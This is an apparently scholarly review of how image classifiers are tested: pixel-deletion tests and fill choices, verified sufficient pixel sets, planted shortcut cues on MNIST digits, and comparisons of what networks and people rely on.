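*Back to the Baseline* compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that their ranking in the deletion test changed a great deal depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. Even a linear classifier shows part of the reason. Setting a pixel to zero changes the score by the pixel's weight times its value, while adding random noise changes the score by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's value.

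In the toy classifier, black fill ranks the bar and speck first and the empty area last. Adding noise between 0 and 1 to one group at a time, with values above full ink allowed, ranks the empty area first, because the noise lowers the log-odds by 3 on average there and raises them everywhere else.

Studies from 2026 found more stability. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, tested three attribution methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, with three fills. They scored each method by the network's average confidence as they restored the top-ranked pixels first, minus its average confidence as they deleted those pixels first, so a higher score is better.

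| Attribution method | Noise | Black | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, scores 44 per cent lower with blur than with black. The researchers trained it to do well on this kind of score with all three fills, which helps to explain why it ranks first.

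Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Learn to Rank*, using 50,000 photographs and a vision transformer. They filled the deleted pixels with black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the photograph. Their own method lowered the average confidence during deletion to 0.120 with black, 0.133 with the average colour and 0.162 with blur, so blur apparently removes the least information. The ranking of the ten entries in the comparison was the same with every fill, except that two adjacent entries swapped places.

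Schinagl and colleagues' other measures were less stable. One dims each part of the photograph according to its attribution score and records how much the network's confidence falls. On this measure, the method TIS did best with black and blur, while ViT-CX did best with the average colour. They also compared TIS with a method called MDA by restoring the top-ranked pixels. TIS scored higher on the full set of photographs, by 0.638 to 0.611 averaged over the three fills. MDA scored higher, by 0.856 to 0.761, under its developers' own protocol, which adjusts the blur to each photograph and uses only images that the network classifies with high confidence. Since both the fill and the images changed, we can't tell which of them reversed the result.

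In a smaller test with 1,000 images, *MambaLIFT* did better than a version of integrated gradients, whether the replacement pixels were the average colour or blurred. Trędowicz and colleagues also scored their maps with two fills, the average and estimates from neighbouring pixels.

The newer studies don't really contradict *Back to the Baseline*, which tested a wider range of fills, including shuffled pixels and altered spatial frequencies, and more methods of similar quality. They suggest that a large difference between two attribution methods usually remains when one common fill is replaced with another. They support conclusions about a single cue less well, because the order of the methods can stay the same while the measured effects nearly halve. None of them used MNIST, where black is the background. A claim about a cue in a digit is more convincing if the cue matters whether its pixels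 are replaced with black, the average or plausible contents, since these fills fail in different ways.

### How much is missing

A deletion test also needs to control for the amount deleted, which studies measure in different ways. "Half of the pixels" can mean half of the frame or half of the ink. For random deletion with black fill, the two are nearly equivalent, because deleting a random half of the frame removes half of the ink on average and leaves the blank paper unchanged. They differ for the average fill, which turns blank paper near the middle of the frame grey, and for any method that doesn't select pixels at random.

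In *A Neural Spiking Approach Compared to Deep Feedforward Networks on Stepwise Pixel Erasement*, Larisch, Teichmann and Hamker (2019) erased only inked pixels, in steps of 5 per cent. They compared two convolutional networks, VGG13 and a version of LeNet-5, with a spiking network, whose units send brief pulses as nerve cells do. On intact digits, VGG13 got 99.41 per cent right, LeNet-5 99.24 per cent and the spiking network 98.08 per cent. With a quarter of the inked pixels erased, VGG13 was still the most accurate, but the spiking network was now more accurate than LeNet-5.

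Accuracy on intact digits is a poor guide to how well a network classifies digits with missing pixels. Enlarging LeNet-5's filters from 3×3 to 9×9 or 18×18 pixels made it more robust to missing pixels, though its accuracy on intact digits fell to 99.03 and 98.77 per cent respectively. A wide filter presumably combines so many pixels that a few gaps matter less. Adding more filters of the same size had no clear effect. The same deletion may therefore change one network's label but not another's, even if both use the same strokes.

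### Scattered and connected holes

Two deletions of the same size can also have very different effects. The blog post *How occlusion structure breaks CNN digit recognition* tested this with a small convolutional network on Moving MNIST, in which digits drift across a larger frame. It compared four kinds of hole that covered the same share of the image. Independent random pixels did the least damage, clustered patterns did more, and smooth blobs and triangles did the most. The connected holes also made the network's confidence a less reliable guide to whether it was right. The post reports one network and no test on people, but we would expect this result because neighbouring pixels are redundant. If an experimenter deletes half of the pixels at random, the chance that a given 5×5 square loses all 25 is about one in 34 million. A connected hole can easily cover the whole square and remove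 a stretch of the stroke.

The effect of a hole's shape depends on the fill, and it can differ between photographs and digits. In Srinivas and Fleuret's tests on photographs, scattered black dots were very disruptive, probably because they created sharp edges everywhere, which black dots on a digit's blank background do not.

Covering a digit with another digit is an extreme case because the fill contains strong evidence for a different label. Tsybina and colleagues tested this in 2026, with and without a preprocessing stage that simulates nerve cells and astrocytes, the cells that support them. They trained the networks on digits of varying size and position. The table gives accuracy with half the image area covered, after training with digits scaled to between 10 and 100 per cent.

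| Preprocessing | Vision transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68% | 55% |
| simulated cells | 74% | 72% |
| simulated cells, limited to some of the digits | 87% | 87% |

When trained on a narrower range of sizes (40 to 100 per cent), the plain transformer reached 77 per cent and the best version reached 90. Most of the gain from 68 to 87 per cent comes from the version that limits the preprocessing to a chosen subset of the ten digits. If that subset includes the correct digit, it works partly as a hint.

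Ordinary image filters didn't help because they can't separate the covering digit from the one underneath. A person might also struggle to do this if nothing indicates which digit is on top. These accuracies measure how well a network recognizes the original digit when another covers it, but give little information about which strokes of the original it needs.

### The same hole somewhere else

An experimenter can separate the loss of a cue from the reaction to a hole by making a second hole of the same size, shape and fill elsewhere in the image. A 5×5 patch on an MNIST digit has 575 other possible positions, so it is easy to try them all. If 60 of them lower the log-odds at least as much as the hole over the suspected cue, the cue is not unusually important. Hesse and colleagues' random patches were a control of this kind. Scattered random pixels would not be a fair control for a connected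 cue, because deleting them does less damage to digits whatever they cover.

With black fill, the control patches should also erase about as much ink as the original patch. Most of the 575 positions contain little or no ink, and blackening them changes almost nothing, so nearly any patch on a stroke would look important by comparison. If the experimenter adds ink to an empty area instead, the control patches should gain about as much ink as that area does.

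In the reverse test, which keeps a few pixels and deletes the rest, the control is to keep a set of the same size and shape from another part of the digit. The experimenter should also record the label the network gives the fill alone, because the surviving pixels contribute nothing to a label that the fill would have received anyway. *Back to the Baseline* found that, for most of its fills, the network confidently labeled an image containing only the fill. The toy classifier does the same with a black image, which it labels "1".

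## Proving that a set of pixels is enough

A stricter test than any single fill is whether a set of pixels preserves the label whatever values the other pixels take. There are too many combinations of values to try them all, so researchers have to prove mathematically that the label stays the same.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, define such a set with a radius ε, which limits how far the other pixels may move. Let S be a set of pixels in an image x, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. In the version that limits each pixel separately, S is sufficient if

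label(x_S, y) = label(x) for every y with |yᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i outside S

where x_S holds the pixels in S at their original values and y gives the values of all the others. The set is *provably sufficient* if someone has proved this. Pixels outside S are *free*. If ε is 1, free pixels can take any value, so the guarantee covers black, grey, noise and every other fill. If ε is 0.1, a pixel with full ink can fade only to 0.9.

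### Freeing one pixel at a time

The basic procedure relies on a *verifier*, a program that tries to prove statements about a network.

1. Start with every pixel fixed at its original value.
2. Choose a pixel and ask the verifier whether the label can change if this pixel becomes free, along with those already freed.
3. If the label can't change, leave the pixel free. If it can, fix the pixel for good.
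4. Repeat until every pixel has had one turn. The fixed pixels are the explanation.

An MNIST image takes 784 queries, one for each pixel. One pass is enough because freeing more pixels only adds to the images on which the label has to hold. If freeing a pixel breaks the guarantee early in the pass, it would also break it at the end. The final set is therefore minimal, and removing any pixel or group of pixels from it breaks the guarantee. The search with one fill ensures only that no single pixel can be removed.

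The toy classifier labels an image "7" whenever z is above 0. When ε = 1, the worst case is that the free pixels with ink go blank and the empty free pixels fill with ink.

| Group tried | Lowest z if this group is also free | Result |
|---|---|---|
| bar | 2 | free |
| speck | −1 | fixed |
| stem | 1 | free |
| empty area | −5 | fixed |

The procedure returns the speck and the empty area. If it tries the speck before the bar, it returns the bar and the empty area instead. In both cases z is at least 1. The bar alone isn't enough, because ink in the empty area can bring z down to −5. The bar was enough by itself with black fill only because that fill kept the empty area blank. The proof therefore shows that the absence of ink is part of the evidence for the 7. It also shows that an explanation of the 7 can be proved correct even if it omits the bar and consists only of a speck and a blank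 area.

A pixel belongs to every sufficient set exactly when freeing it alone can change the label. The empty area appears in both sets because ink there can take z from 5 to −1, which changes the label. The bar and the speck can replace each other, so either may be missing from a proved set even though the classifier gives weight to both.

### How a verifier works

The toy classifier is easy to verify because each group can change z in only one direction, whatever the other groups contain. In a network with hidden layers, the effect of a pixel can depend on the rest of the image. A verifier for such a network commonly starts with the range of values each pixel may take, computes the range of each unit in the next layer, and continues to the scores. If the lowest possible score for the original label is above the highest possible score for every other label, the label can't change.

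Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three inputs and two labels, which score 15 and 46. When they fix the second and third inputs and let the first vary from 0 to 1, the first label's score stays between 15 and 22 and the second's between 46 and 55. The ranges don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs are enough to guarantee the prediction.

Ranges can include values the network can never produce. If two units both copy the same pixel, their difference is always 0, but their separate ranges would allow anything from −1 to 1. Overlapping ranges therefore don't show whether the label can change. The verifier can look for a *counterexample*, an allowed image with a different label, or split the problem into cases that give tighter ranges. The number of cases can double with each split, so researchers set a time limit. If time runs out, the procedure keeps the pixel fixed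 as a precaution. The resulting set is still sufficient, but it may not be minimal.

To save time, Bassan and colleagues merge units that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose ranges contain those of the original. Anything they prove about the smaller network also holds for the original. If a proof fails, they check whether the counterexample works on the original network. If it doesn't, they undo some of the merging and try again. In their example, the third input alone is enough, but a heavily merged network gives overlapping ranges of 4 to 28 and 17 to 59, so the proof fails. With less merging, the ranges are 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds.

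### A minimal set may not be the smallest

In the toy classifier with ε = 0.6, freeing a group can lower z by at most 0.6 times the group's weight. This maximum is 0.6 for the stem, 1.8 each for the bar and the speck, and 3.6 for the empty area. Since z starts at 5, the maximums for the freed groups must add up to less than 5. Freeing all the inked groups can lower z by 4.2, which leaves the empty area as the whole explanation. Freeing the empty area first allows only the stem to be freed as well, so the explanation is the bar and the speck. Both explanations are minimal, but the second has twice as many groups.

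*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds of this kind to free many pixels at once. It can't free every pixel that is harmless by itself, because freeing several of them together can change the label. At ε = 1, freeing either the bar or the speck keeps the label "7", but freeing both brings z to −1. The method bounds how much each pixel can help each rival label, then frees pixels for as long as the bounds guarantee that no rival can win. With one rival, the best strategy is to free the pixels with the smallest bounds first. A digit has nine rivals, each with its own limit on the total, so the method uses a shortcut that gives nearly the same result as an exact solution.

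The order in which pixels are tested also affects the size of the set in practice. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban tried four orders on one fully connected MNIST network in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2026) and got sets averaging 77, 83, 94 and 102 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues point out that choosing a good order is circular, since it requires knowing which pixels matter before the explanation is available.

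Finding the smallest set is much harder than finding a minimal one. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* proves that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for networks whose units replace negative values with zero. This means that it is among the hardest problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Solutions to the more familiar NP-complete problems are quick to check, but here even checking a proposed set is hard, because it requires showing that no allowed image changes the label. With a single fill, checking takes one run of the network, and the problem is NP-complete.

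Getting close to the smallest set is also hard. For an image with n pixels, guaranteeing a set within a factor of slightly less than √n of the smallest is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard. For a 784-pixel digit, √n is 28. These results concern the worst case over all networks. They don't rule out methods that usually find small sets for trained networks, but we can't expect such methods to guarantee small sets.

### Results on MNIST

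The table gives average results for two of the 2026 methods.

| Study | Network | ε | Pixels in the set | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Palma and colleagues | fully connected, 20 hidden units | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | fully connected, 100 hidden units | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
| De Palma and colleagues | convolutional, 3 layers | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
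| De Palma and colleagues | convolutional, 7 layers | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | fully connected | 0.05 | 224 | 14 seconds |
| Boumazouza and colleagues | convolutional | 0.05 | 114 | 34 seconds |

An earlier method, VeriX+, produced sets of 280 and 160 pixels for the last two networks, in 14 and 57 seconds. These sets were also minimal, which again shows that a minimal set can be much larger than the smallest one. In 2025, Bassan and colleagues' merging similarly cut the average time for an MNIST image from 208 to 122 seconds. With a limit of 100 seconds, it left 204 pixels in the set instead of 409.

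The sets for the larger networks are hard to use as explanations. The seven-layer network has about 230,000 units, and its average set contains 457 pixels, or 58 per cent of the image. MNIST digits fit in a box of 400 pixels, so a set that large has to include blank pixels outside the box. De Palma and colleagues themselves describe the ordinary proved set for one digit as too large to be meaningful.

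Much of the size of these sets comes from queries that ran out of time. With the ordinary procedure and 60 seconds per query, the verifier didn't find a single counterexample on the two convolutional networks. Every pixel in those networks' sets was included because its query timed out, so none was shown to be necessary for the guarantee.

De Palma and colleagues therefore changed the procedure so that undecided pixels also vary while it tests later ones, which gives the verifier more images in which to find a counterexample. For the seven-layer network, it found counterexamples for an average of 207 of the 457 pixels and left about 249 undecided. In one digit, the pixels with counterexamples suggest a readable change into another digit. But those pixels aren't sufficient by themselves, since the guarantee also requires the undecided ones to stay fixed. The averages are also rough, because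 they cover the first ten test images for the three-layer network and only the first three for the seven-layer one, all from the students' messier handwriting.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, report smaller sets and shorter times, but their proof concerns a single rival label chosen by the user, such as "9" for an image of a 4. The method ranks the pixels by how strongly the rival's score responds to them, then looks for the largest number of top-ranked pixels that can vary by ε without the rival's score catching up. This binary search takes about ten queries.

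On a fully connected MNIST network, this gave 121 pixels in 12 seconds, while VeriX, the predecessor of VeriX+, gave 472 pixels in 700 seconds. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 121 pixels may change and the 472 must stay the same. The guarantee also covers only one rival digit, so the network could still classify the 4 as some other digit.

Wang and colleagues ran a separate test that is closer to a test of sufficiency. They kept the 121 pixels and altered the rest of the image using content from images of the rival digit. In 97 per cent of trials, the label didn't switch to the rival. They also applied the method to a network with about 694,000 weights, which took around a minute per image. For the larger networks, they used a technique they credit to a paper on probabilistic robustness analysis, so the guarantees for those networks may hold only with high probability.

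### A small ε leaves the digit in place

In the MNIST results above, a sufficient set guarantees the label only against small changes to the free pixels. Even at ε = 0.25, a free pixel with full ink keeps at least three-quarters of it. At ε = 0.05, a 7 whose bar is entirely free still has a clearly visible bar. These proofs therefore don't show that the label would stay the same if someone deleted the free pixels.

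In the toy classifier, z can fall by at most 13ε if every group is free. For any ε below about 0.38, the label can't change, so the smallest sufficient set contains no pixels, even though blanking the whole image changes the label to "1". At such a radius, the empty set shows that the classifier withstands small changes, but not which cues it uses. Boumazouza and colleagues' averages include only images whose label a change within ε can alter. De Palma and colleagues' convolutional networks were trained for robustness up to 0.2 on MNIST, which may be why the tests used 0.25.

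Experiments in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* confirm that a set of pixels can keep the label when the other pixels change slightly, yet lose it when they are deleted. The small changes came from an *attack*, a search for changes that alter the label, which moved the other pixels by up to 0.12. Sets from Carter and colleagues' search kept the label on 98.1 per cent of MNIST images under attack, but on only 46.1 per cent when the other pixels were black. For Anchors, which uses random sampling to judge whether a set is enough, the figures were 97.5 and 16.1 per cent.

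A failed attack doesn't prove that a set is sufficient, either. When Bassan and colleagues used a verifier to check sets from the same two methods, only 22 per cent of the first method's sets and 25 per cent of the second's counted as sufficient. The networks differed, and the radii may have too, so the gap between these figures and the attack results doesn't measure how many counterexamples the attacks missed. It is still a reason not to treat failed attacks and verification as interchangeable.

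The main proposal in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* is to train a network to select its own sufficient set. The network gives the image a label and each pixel a score, and the high-scoring pixels form the set. Training runs the network again with the other pixels altered, and penalises label changes and large sets. With attacks of up to 0.12 during training, the MNIST network selected an average of 1.42 per cent of the pixels, about 11, and kept its label in 99.3 per cent of attacks. It produced each set in about a millionth of a second.

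This is much faster than using a verifier and gives far smaller sets, but it does not prove that the sets are sufficient. It is also unclear how much the 11 pixels contribute, because training against attacks tends to make a network robust, and a robust network might give the same label with no pixels fixed. When the training filled the other pixels with black instead, the average set grew to 23.7 per cent of the image.

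With random values as the fill, about five pixels were enough in 99.1 per cent of cases. But the network selects those pixels after processing the whole image, and it learns to select them and to classify from them at the same time. It could therefore learn a code in which the choice of pixels gives away the label, even if the pixels don't show part of a digit. The selected dots may have given away the label in the same way on CIFAR-10.

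### Guarding against images nobody would write

A larger ε would bring the proofs closer to deletion, but it would also allow more images that no one would write. Each free pixel can take its own value, so the allowed images include strokes with arbitrary patterns of grey. These strange images don't weaken a proof that a set is enough, because the proof also covers the realistic ones, but they make it harder to interpret why a particular pixel is in the set.

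Suppose the toy classifier's log-odds include an extra term, −12s(1 − s). Like the similar term in the discussion of fill values, it is zero when the speck has full ink or none. At ε = 1, the bar and the empty area are no longer enough, because a speck with 0.375 of full ink lowers z to −0.69. Fixing the stem as well raises the lowest value to 0.31, so the bar, the stem and the empty area form a minimal set. The stem is needed only because of a grey speck that never occurs in the training data.

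A proof also can't show that people would understand the set. Wang and colleagues call for user studies to find out whether experts can act on their explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues compare proved sets only by size, since the verifier has already proved each one sufficient. By that measure, the speck and the empty area explain the original toy classifier's 7 as well as the bar and the empty area do.

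## Training with a pixel that gives away the label

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary network's training images contain a speck that gives away the label. Experimenters can get round this by adding a *planted cue*, a mark that predicts the label, to the training images. After training, they remove the mark from the test images, or replace it with another digit's mark, and count how often the network still gives the right label.

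Planting a cue in the training images avoids most of the problems with deletion tests. The experimenter knows which pixels make up the cue and what they contained before, so they don't have to choose a fill value. Removing the cue restores an ordinary MNIST digit, so the off-distribution objection mostly doesn't apply. It still applies in part when every training image had the cue, because the network has never seen a digit without it. Leaving the cue off some of the training images would fix that, but would also make the cue less reliable.

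Removing a cue from one image and adding it to another can give different results. Suppose experimenters planted the toy classifier's speck in every 7 and no 1. Removing the speck from the test image leaves the label at "7", but adding it to a bare stem raises z from −1 to 2 and changes the label from "1" to "7".

### One extra pixel per digit

The best-known experiment of this kind is Binary shiftMNIST, from Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. They added a single pixel to each training digit, and its position encoded the class. The test digits had no such pixel. They trained an ordinary ResNet and a *fully invertible* network, which turns the pixel values into an equally long list of numbers from which the image can be calculated exactly. The first ten numbers are the scores for the digits, and the rest don't affect the predicted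 label.

| Network | Training loss | Test digits classified correctly without the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | standard | 26% |
| fully invertible | standard | 43% |
| fully invertible | modified | 65% |

Networks of this kind normally get over 99 per cent of MNIST digits right, and guessing would get about 10 per cent. The ResNet had therefore learned something about the strokes, but very little. With the standard loss, both networks depended heavily on a pixel that people don't need in order to recognize the digit.

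Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training loss, called cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct label. It rewards a network for getting the label right and gives it no reason to use every cue that could have done so. A linear classifier shows how this works. One training step on an image changes the correct label's weight for pixel i by

η(1 − p)xᵢ

where η is the step size, p the confidence in the correct label and xᵢ the pixel's value. The planted pixel has ink in every image of its digit, so its weight grows at every such step, whereas a stroke pixel gains only when the writer happened to put ink there. At the start, p is about 0.1 and 1 − p is 0.9. Once the confidence reaches 0.99, each step is 90 times smaller, for the strokes as well as for the planted pixel. Whatever the classifier has not yet learned about the strokes, it now learns very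 slowly.

The modified loss adds a second classifier, which predicts the digit from the numbers that don't affect the label. Training penalises the network when the second classifier succeeds, which pushes information about the digit into the ten scores. After standard training on ordinary MNIST, with no planted pixel, the second classifier had an error of 0.34 per cent, slightly lower than the 0.39 per cent for the scores themselves. So even a network trained on ordinary digits leaves a great deal of usable evidence out of its scores. Training with the modified loss raised the second classifier's error to 27.7 per cent, while the error for the scores was 0.38 per cent. The remedy is only partial, since the network still mislabelled a third of the Binary shiftMNIST test digits.

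*Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) had already planted cues on digits before this experiment. Its dataset, Decoy MNIST, has a 4×4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner of each image. In training, the square's shade is 255 − 25y for the digit y, and in testing the shade is random. A network that got 96 per cent of ordinary test digits right got 55 per cent on Decoy MNIST. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) put squares in all four corners, and accuracy fell from 98.7 to 72.5 per cent. Further training with feedback on only 189 images brought it back to within 1.7 points of the original. Although these squares are larger than one pixel, they reduced accuracy less than the pixel did for Jacobsen and colleagues' ResNet. The networks differ, which may explain this, but the squares' shades are also harder to tell apart than pixel positions, because those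 for neighbouring digits differ by only 25 grey levels out of 255.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) used the effect to protect images from unauthorised training. For each class, the method searches for the single pixel position and colour that change the images most and most consistently, then makes that change in every image of the class. This change was enough to mislead the training of deep networks.

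### Networks that use the pixel, the digit or both

Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment leaves open why the pixel won, since the strokes also predict the digit almost perfectly. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, looked for a rule. (They put the original drop in accuracy at 100 to 13 per cent. That is close to Jacobsen and colleagues' result for a version with textured backgrounds, where the error was 87.83 per cent, and does not match the one for the pixel.)

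Their main experiments used artificial images that combined two features out of ten, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. After training a ResNet-18 on some of the combinations, they showed it new ones in which the two features belonged to different classes, and recorded which feature the label followed. Features with more pixels won more often. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed, whether the features were shapes, colours or textures. Varying a feature's hue, making it resemble another class's feature, or leaving it out of some training images all made it less preferred. They summarise this as

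preference = signal − noise

where the signal is the number of pixels, and the noise is the sum of three things: how much the feature varies within its class, how much it overlaps with features of other classes, and how often it is missing. (The published formula lists "predictivity" as the third, but their results only make sense if it means a lack of predictivity.)

By this account, the planted pixel has almost no signal but no noise either, because it is in the same place in every image of its digit and never appears with another digit. A handwritten digit has over a hundred inked pixels on average, but their positions vary between writers. If the account is right, making images of the same digit more alike should lead the network to rely less on the planted pixel and more on the digit itself.

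Wolff and Wolff tested this by repeating Binary shiftMNIST with six training sets. They used an ordinary MNIST classifier to rank digits by how close they were to the average for their class, and chose sets ranging from the closest 1 per cent to all of MNIST. They tested each network on digits without the pixel, on the pixel without a digit, and on both together, and averaged the results over five training runs.

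| Training digits | Digit alone | Pixel alone | Digit and pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| all of MNIST | poor | good | good |
| moderately alike | poor | poor | good |
| very much alike | good | poor | good |

The shift occurred as predicted. The smaller sets also had fewer distinct digits, but this can't explain why the networks recognized the digits better, because it should make handwriting harder to learn.

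The middle row shows how a deletion test can mislead when it is run alone. Removing the pixel ruins these networks' answers, but so does keeping only the pixel, so the pixel is necessary but not sufficient. An experimenter who ran only the first test would conclude that the networks relied on the pixel as those in the top row do, while one who ran only the second would conclude that the pixel hardly mattered.

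The account is weak as a formula because it has no units and doesn't specify how many pixels of signal make up for a given amount of variation. Either result for one pixel against a hundred would have been consistent with it. The experiment supports only the account's prediction about direction.

### A cue that is sometimes wrong

A planted pixel that always matches the label is an extreme case. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the cue's reliability in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They drew the strokes of handwritten digits (from a collection other than MNIST) in textures, and set the probability that the texture matched the digit. They then trained simple classifiers on ten fixed representations of the images, including raw pixels and the outputs of large pretrained networks. The last two columns give results for images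 whose texture belonged to a different digit.

| Texture matches the digit in training | Accuracy with the same reliability in testing | Accuracy with a conflicting texture | Labels that followed the conflicting texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Most of the increase in reliance on the texture occurs between the last two rows. When the texture is wrong for a quarter of the training images, a classifier that follows it has a high loss on those images, so the strokes still influence its predictions. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this reliance, because it rises even as accuracy falls sharply on images where the texture and strokes indicate different digits.

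The results were worse for networks that Park and colleagues trained themselves. They trained the networks first with a texture of chosen reliability, then for one pass through images in which the texture was a strong cue. A small convolutional network got 63.3 per cent of conflicting images right after an early reliability of 25 per cent, and 12.5 per cent after 75 per cent. A small network based on attention, the mechanism used in transformers, did better, getting 95.4 per cent right after an early reliability of 25 per cent and 48.0 per cent after 100 per cent. With CIFAR-10 photographs, the benefit of an unreliable early cue nearly disappeared after one pass through the second set of images. After 48 passes, every network followed the texture every time.

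Other papers also plant imperfect cues. *Hide and Seek* (2026), a paper on explaining classifiers through concepts, adds a coloured block to 0% to 100% of each class's training images. The gap between accuracy with the block and accuracy on clean images widens from near zero as the share grows. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) pastes pictures of clothing onto photographs and adds a patch, background or tint that matches the class with a probability of 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95. Such training sets include images in which the cue is absent or misleading, so the network has already trained on that kind of image before it is tested on one.

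### Digits on striped backgrounds

*Deep Concept Removal* (Klochkov, Ton and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a network that relies on a planted cue can be made to read the digit instead, using MNIST digits on striped backgrounds. The stripes for digit j had an angle of πj/5 radians, or 36° times j, and the test digits had no stripes. This cue may be weaker than it looks, because the stripes behind a 5 are turned by 180° from those behind a 0. Unless the pattern looks different upside down, the two digits have the same stripes, as do 1 and 6, 2 and 7, 3 and 8, and 4 and 9. The network would then need the strokes to tell the digits in each pair apart.

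Their method fits a linear classifier to the outputs of one of the network's layers, to separate images with stripes from images without. It then adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to ‖v‖², the sum of the squares of the classifier's weights v. Large weights are a sign that the layer encodes the stripes, so the penalty pushes the network to stop encoding them.

Klochkov and colleagues first applied the penalty only to the layer before the output. Two convolutional networks then classified up to 98 per cent of plain digits correctly, and a third 84 per cent. The third network's middle layers were much wider than its last ones, and adding the penalty to the widest layer raised its accuracy to about 98 per cent. For a small ResNet, accuracy on plain digits ranged from 19.7 to 95.6 per cent, depending on which layers had the penalty. (The column headings in the published table seem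 to be swapped, since as printed the table shows perfect scores on plain digits and very low ones on the training images.) The best results came from penalising at least four of the six layers before the network narrows sharply.

A network can learn the strokes from striped digits if something stops it from using the stripes, but the experimenters had to know what the cue was. The network also processed plain digits, without their labels, while learning to ignore the stripes. When Klochkov and colleagues instead used striped and plain letters to teach it to ignore the stripes, accuracy was only about 3 per cent lower.

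### When people read a new number and the label stays

A network that depends on one cue should also be insensitive to changes in everything else. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for *invariance examples*, which are edited digits that people read as a new number but the classifier still labels as the old one. To edit an 8, for example, their program finds the most similar training image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then divides the difference between the two images into clusters of pixels and applies only some of them, to keep the edit small. The program does all this without using a classifier.

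Besides edits to a few pixels, Tramèr and colleagues made edits that could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 100 edits of each kind. Forty people labelled the edited digits, mixed with untouched ones. An edit counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new number. The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-18 with five networks designed to withstand small changes. The last two columns give the share of successful edits on which a network gave the number that people read.

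| Edit | People read a new number | Ordinary network agreed | Robust networks agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| few pixels (median 25) | 55% | 80% | 27–58% |
| every pixel, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0–19% |
| every pixel, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 8–27% |

The last two rows are based on a few dozen images at most, and some of the robust networks were not designed for the kind of change being tested. Still, all of them did worse than the ordinary network on every kind of edit. Training a network to keep its label under larger changes makes it keep the label even when those changes turn the digit into another digit.

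A proof of sufficiency can also be correct and still cover images whose label ought to change. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was proven to keep its correct label on 87 per cent of the MNIST test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. For those images, a provably sufficient set at ε = 0.4 needs no pixels. One of the researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and people read a different number in 88 per cent of them. The network agreed with people on only 12 per cent of the 50.

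A network needs evidence that survives the edit to keep its label in such cases. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that in ordinary MNIST this could be the number of pixels above half brightness, which is fairly predictive of an 8 and remains so after changes of up to 0.4. People don't identify an 8 by how much ink it has. Rotating and shifting the digits during training brought robust networks closer to people's answers, but those trained against large changes still agreed with people less than the ordinary network did.

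Jacobsen and colleagues found a more extreme case with their fully invertible network, trained on ordinary MNIST. They combined the ten scores from one digit with the remaining numbers from another, then calculated the image that would produce this combination. It looked like the second digit, but its scores, and so the network's confidence, were exactly those of the first. Such images may be rare among simple edits of strokes, since the ordinary ResNet-18 agreed with people on four-fifths of the successful few-pixel edits, but a search that uses the network's internals can evidently find them.

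### Would people learn the cue?

That people ignore a planted pixel is an assumption, and Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2022) tested a similar one in *Feature blindness*. People and networks learned to sort figures made of 30 to 55 coloured patches into five categories. In one experiment, the figure's overall shape predicted the category perfectly, and so did the position and colour of a single patch. Participants saw each image for a second, guessed its category, and learned whether they were right.

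Malhotra and colleagues tested people and a ResNet50 on images with only one of the two cues. People relied on the shape and scored no better than chance when they had only the patch, while the ResNet50 preferred the patch. The researchers then removed the shape from a fifth of the training images, which made the patch the better cue. People still used the shape, but the network relied almost entirely on the patch. A network pre-trained to favour shape did too, even when only its last layer could change.

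People might have ignored the patch because the shape was easier to use, so another experiment removed the shape and left one other cue. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

| Only useful cue | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| colour of the whole figure | 98.67% |
| average size of the patches | 52.40% |
| colour of one segment | 21.47% |
| position and colour of one patch | 17.47% |

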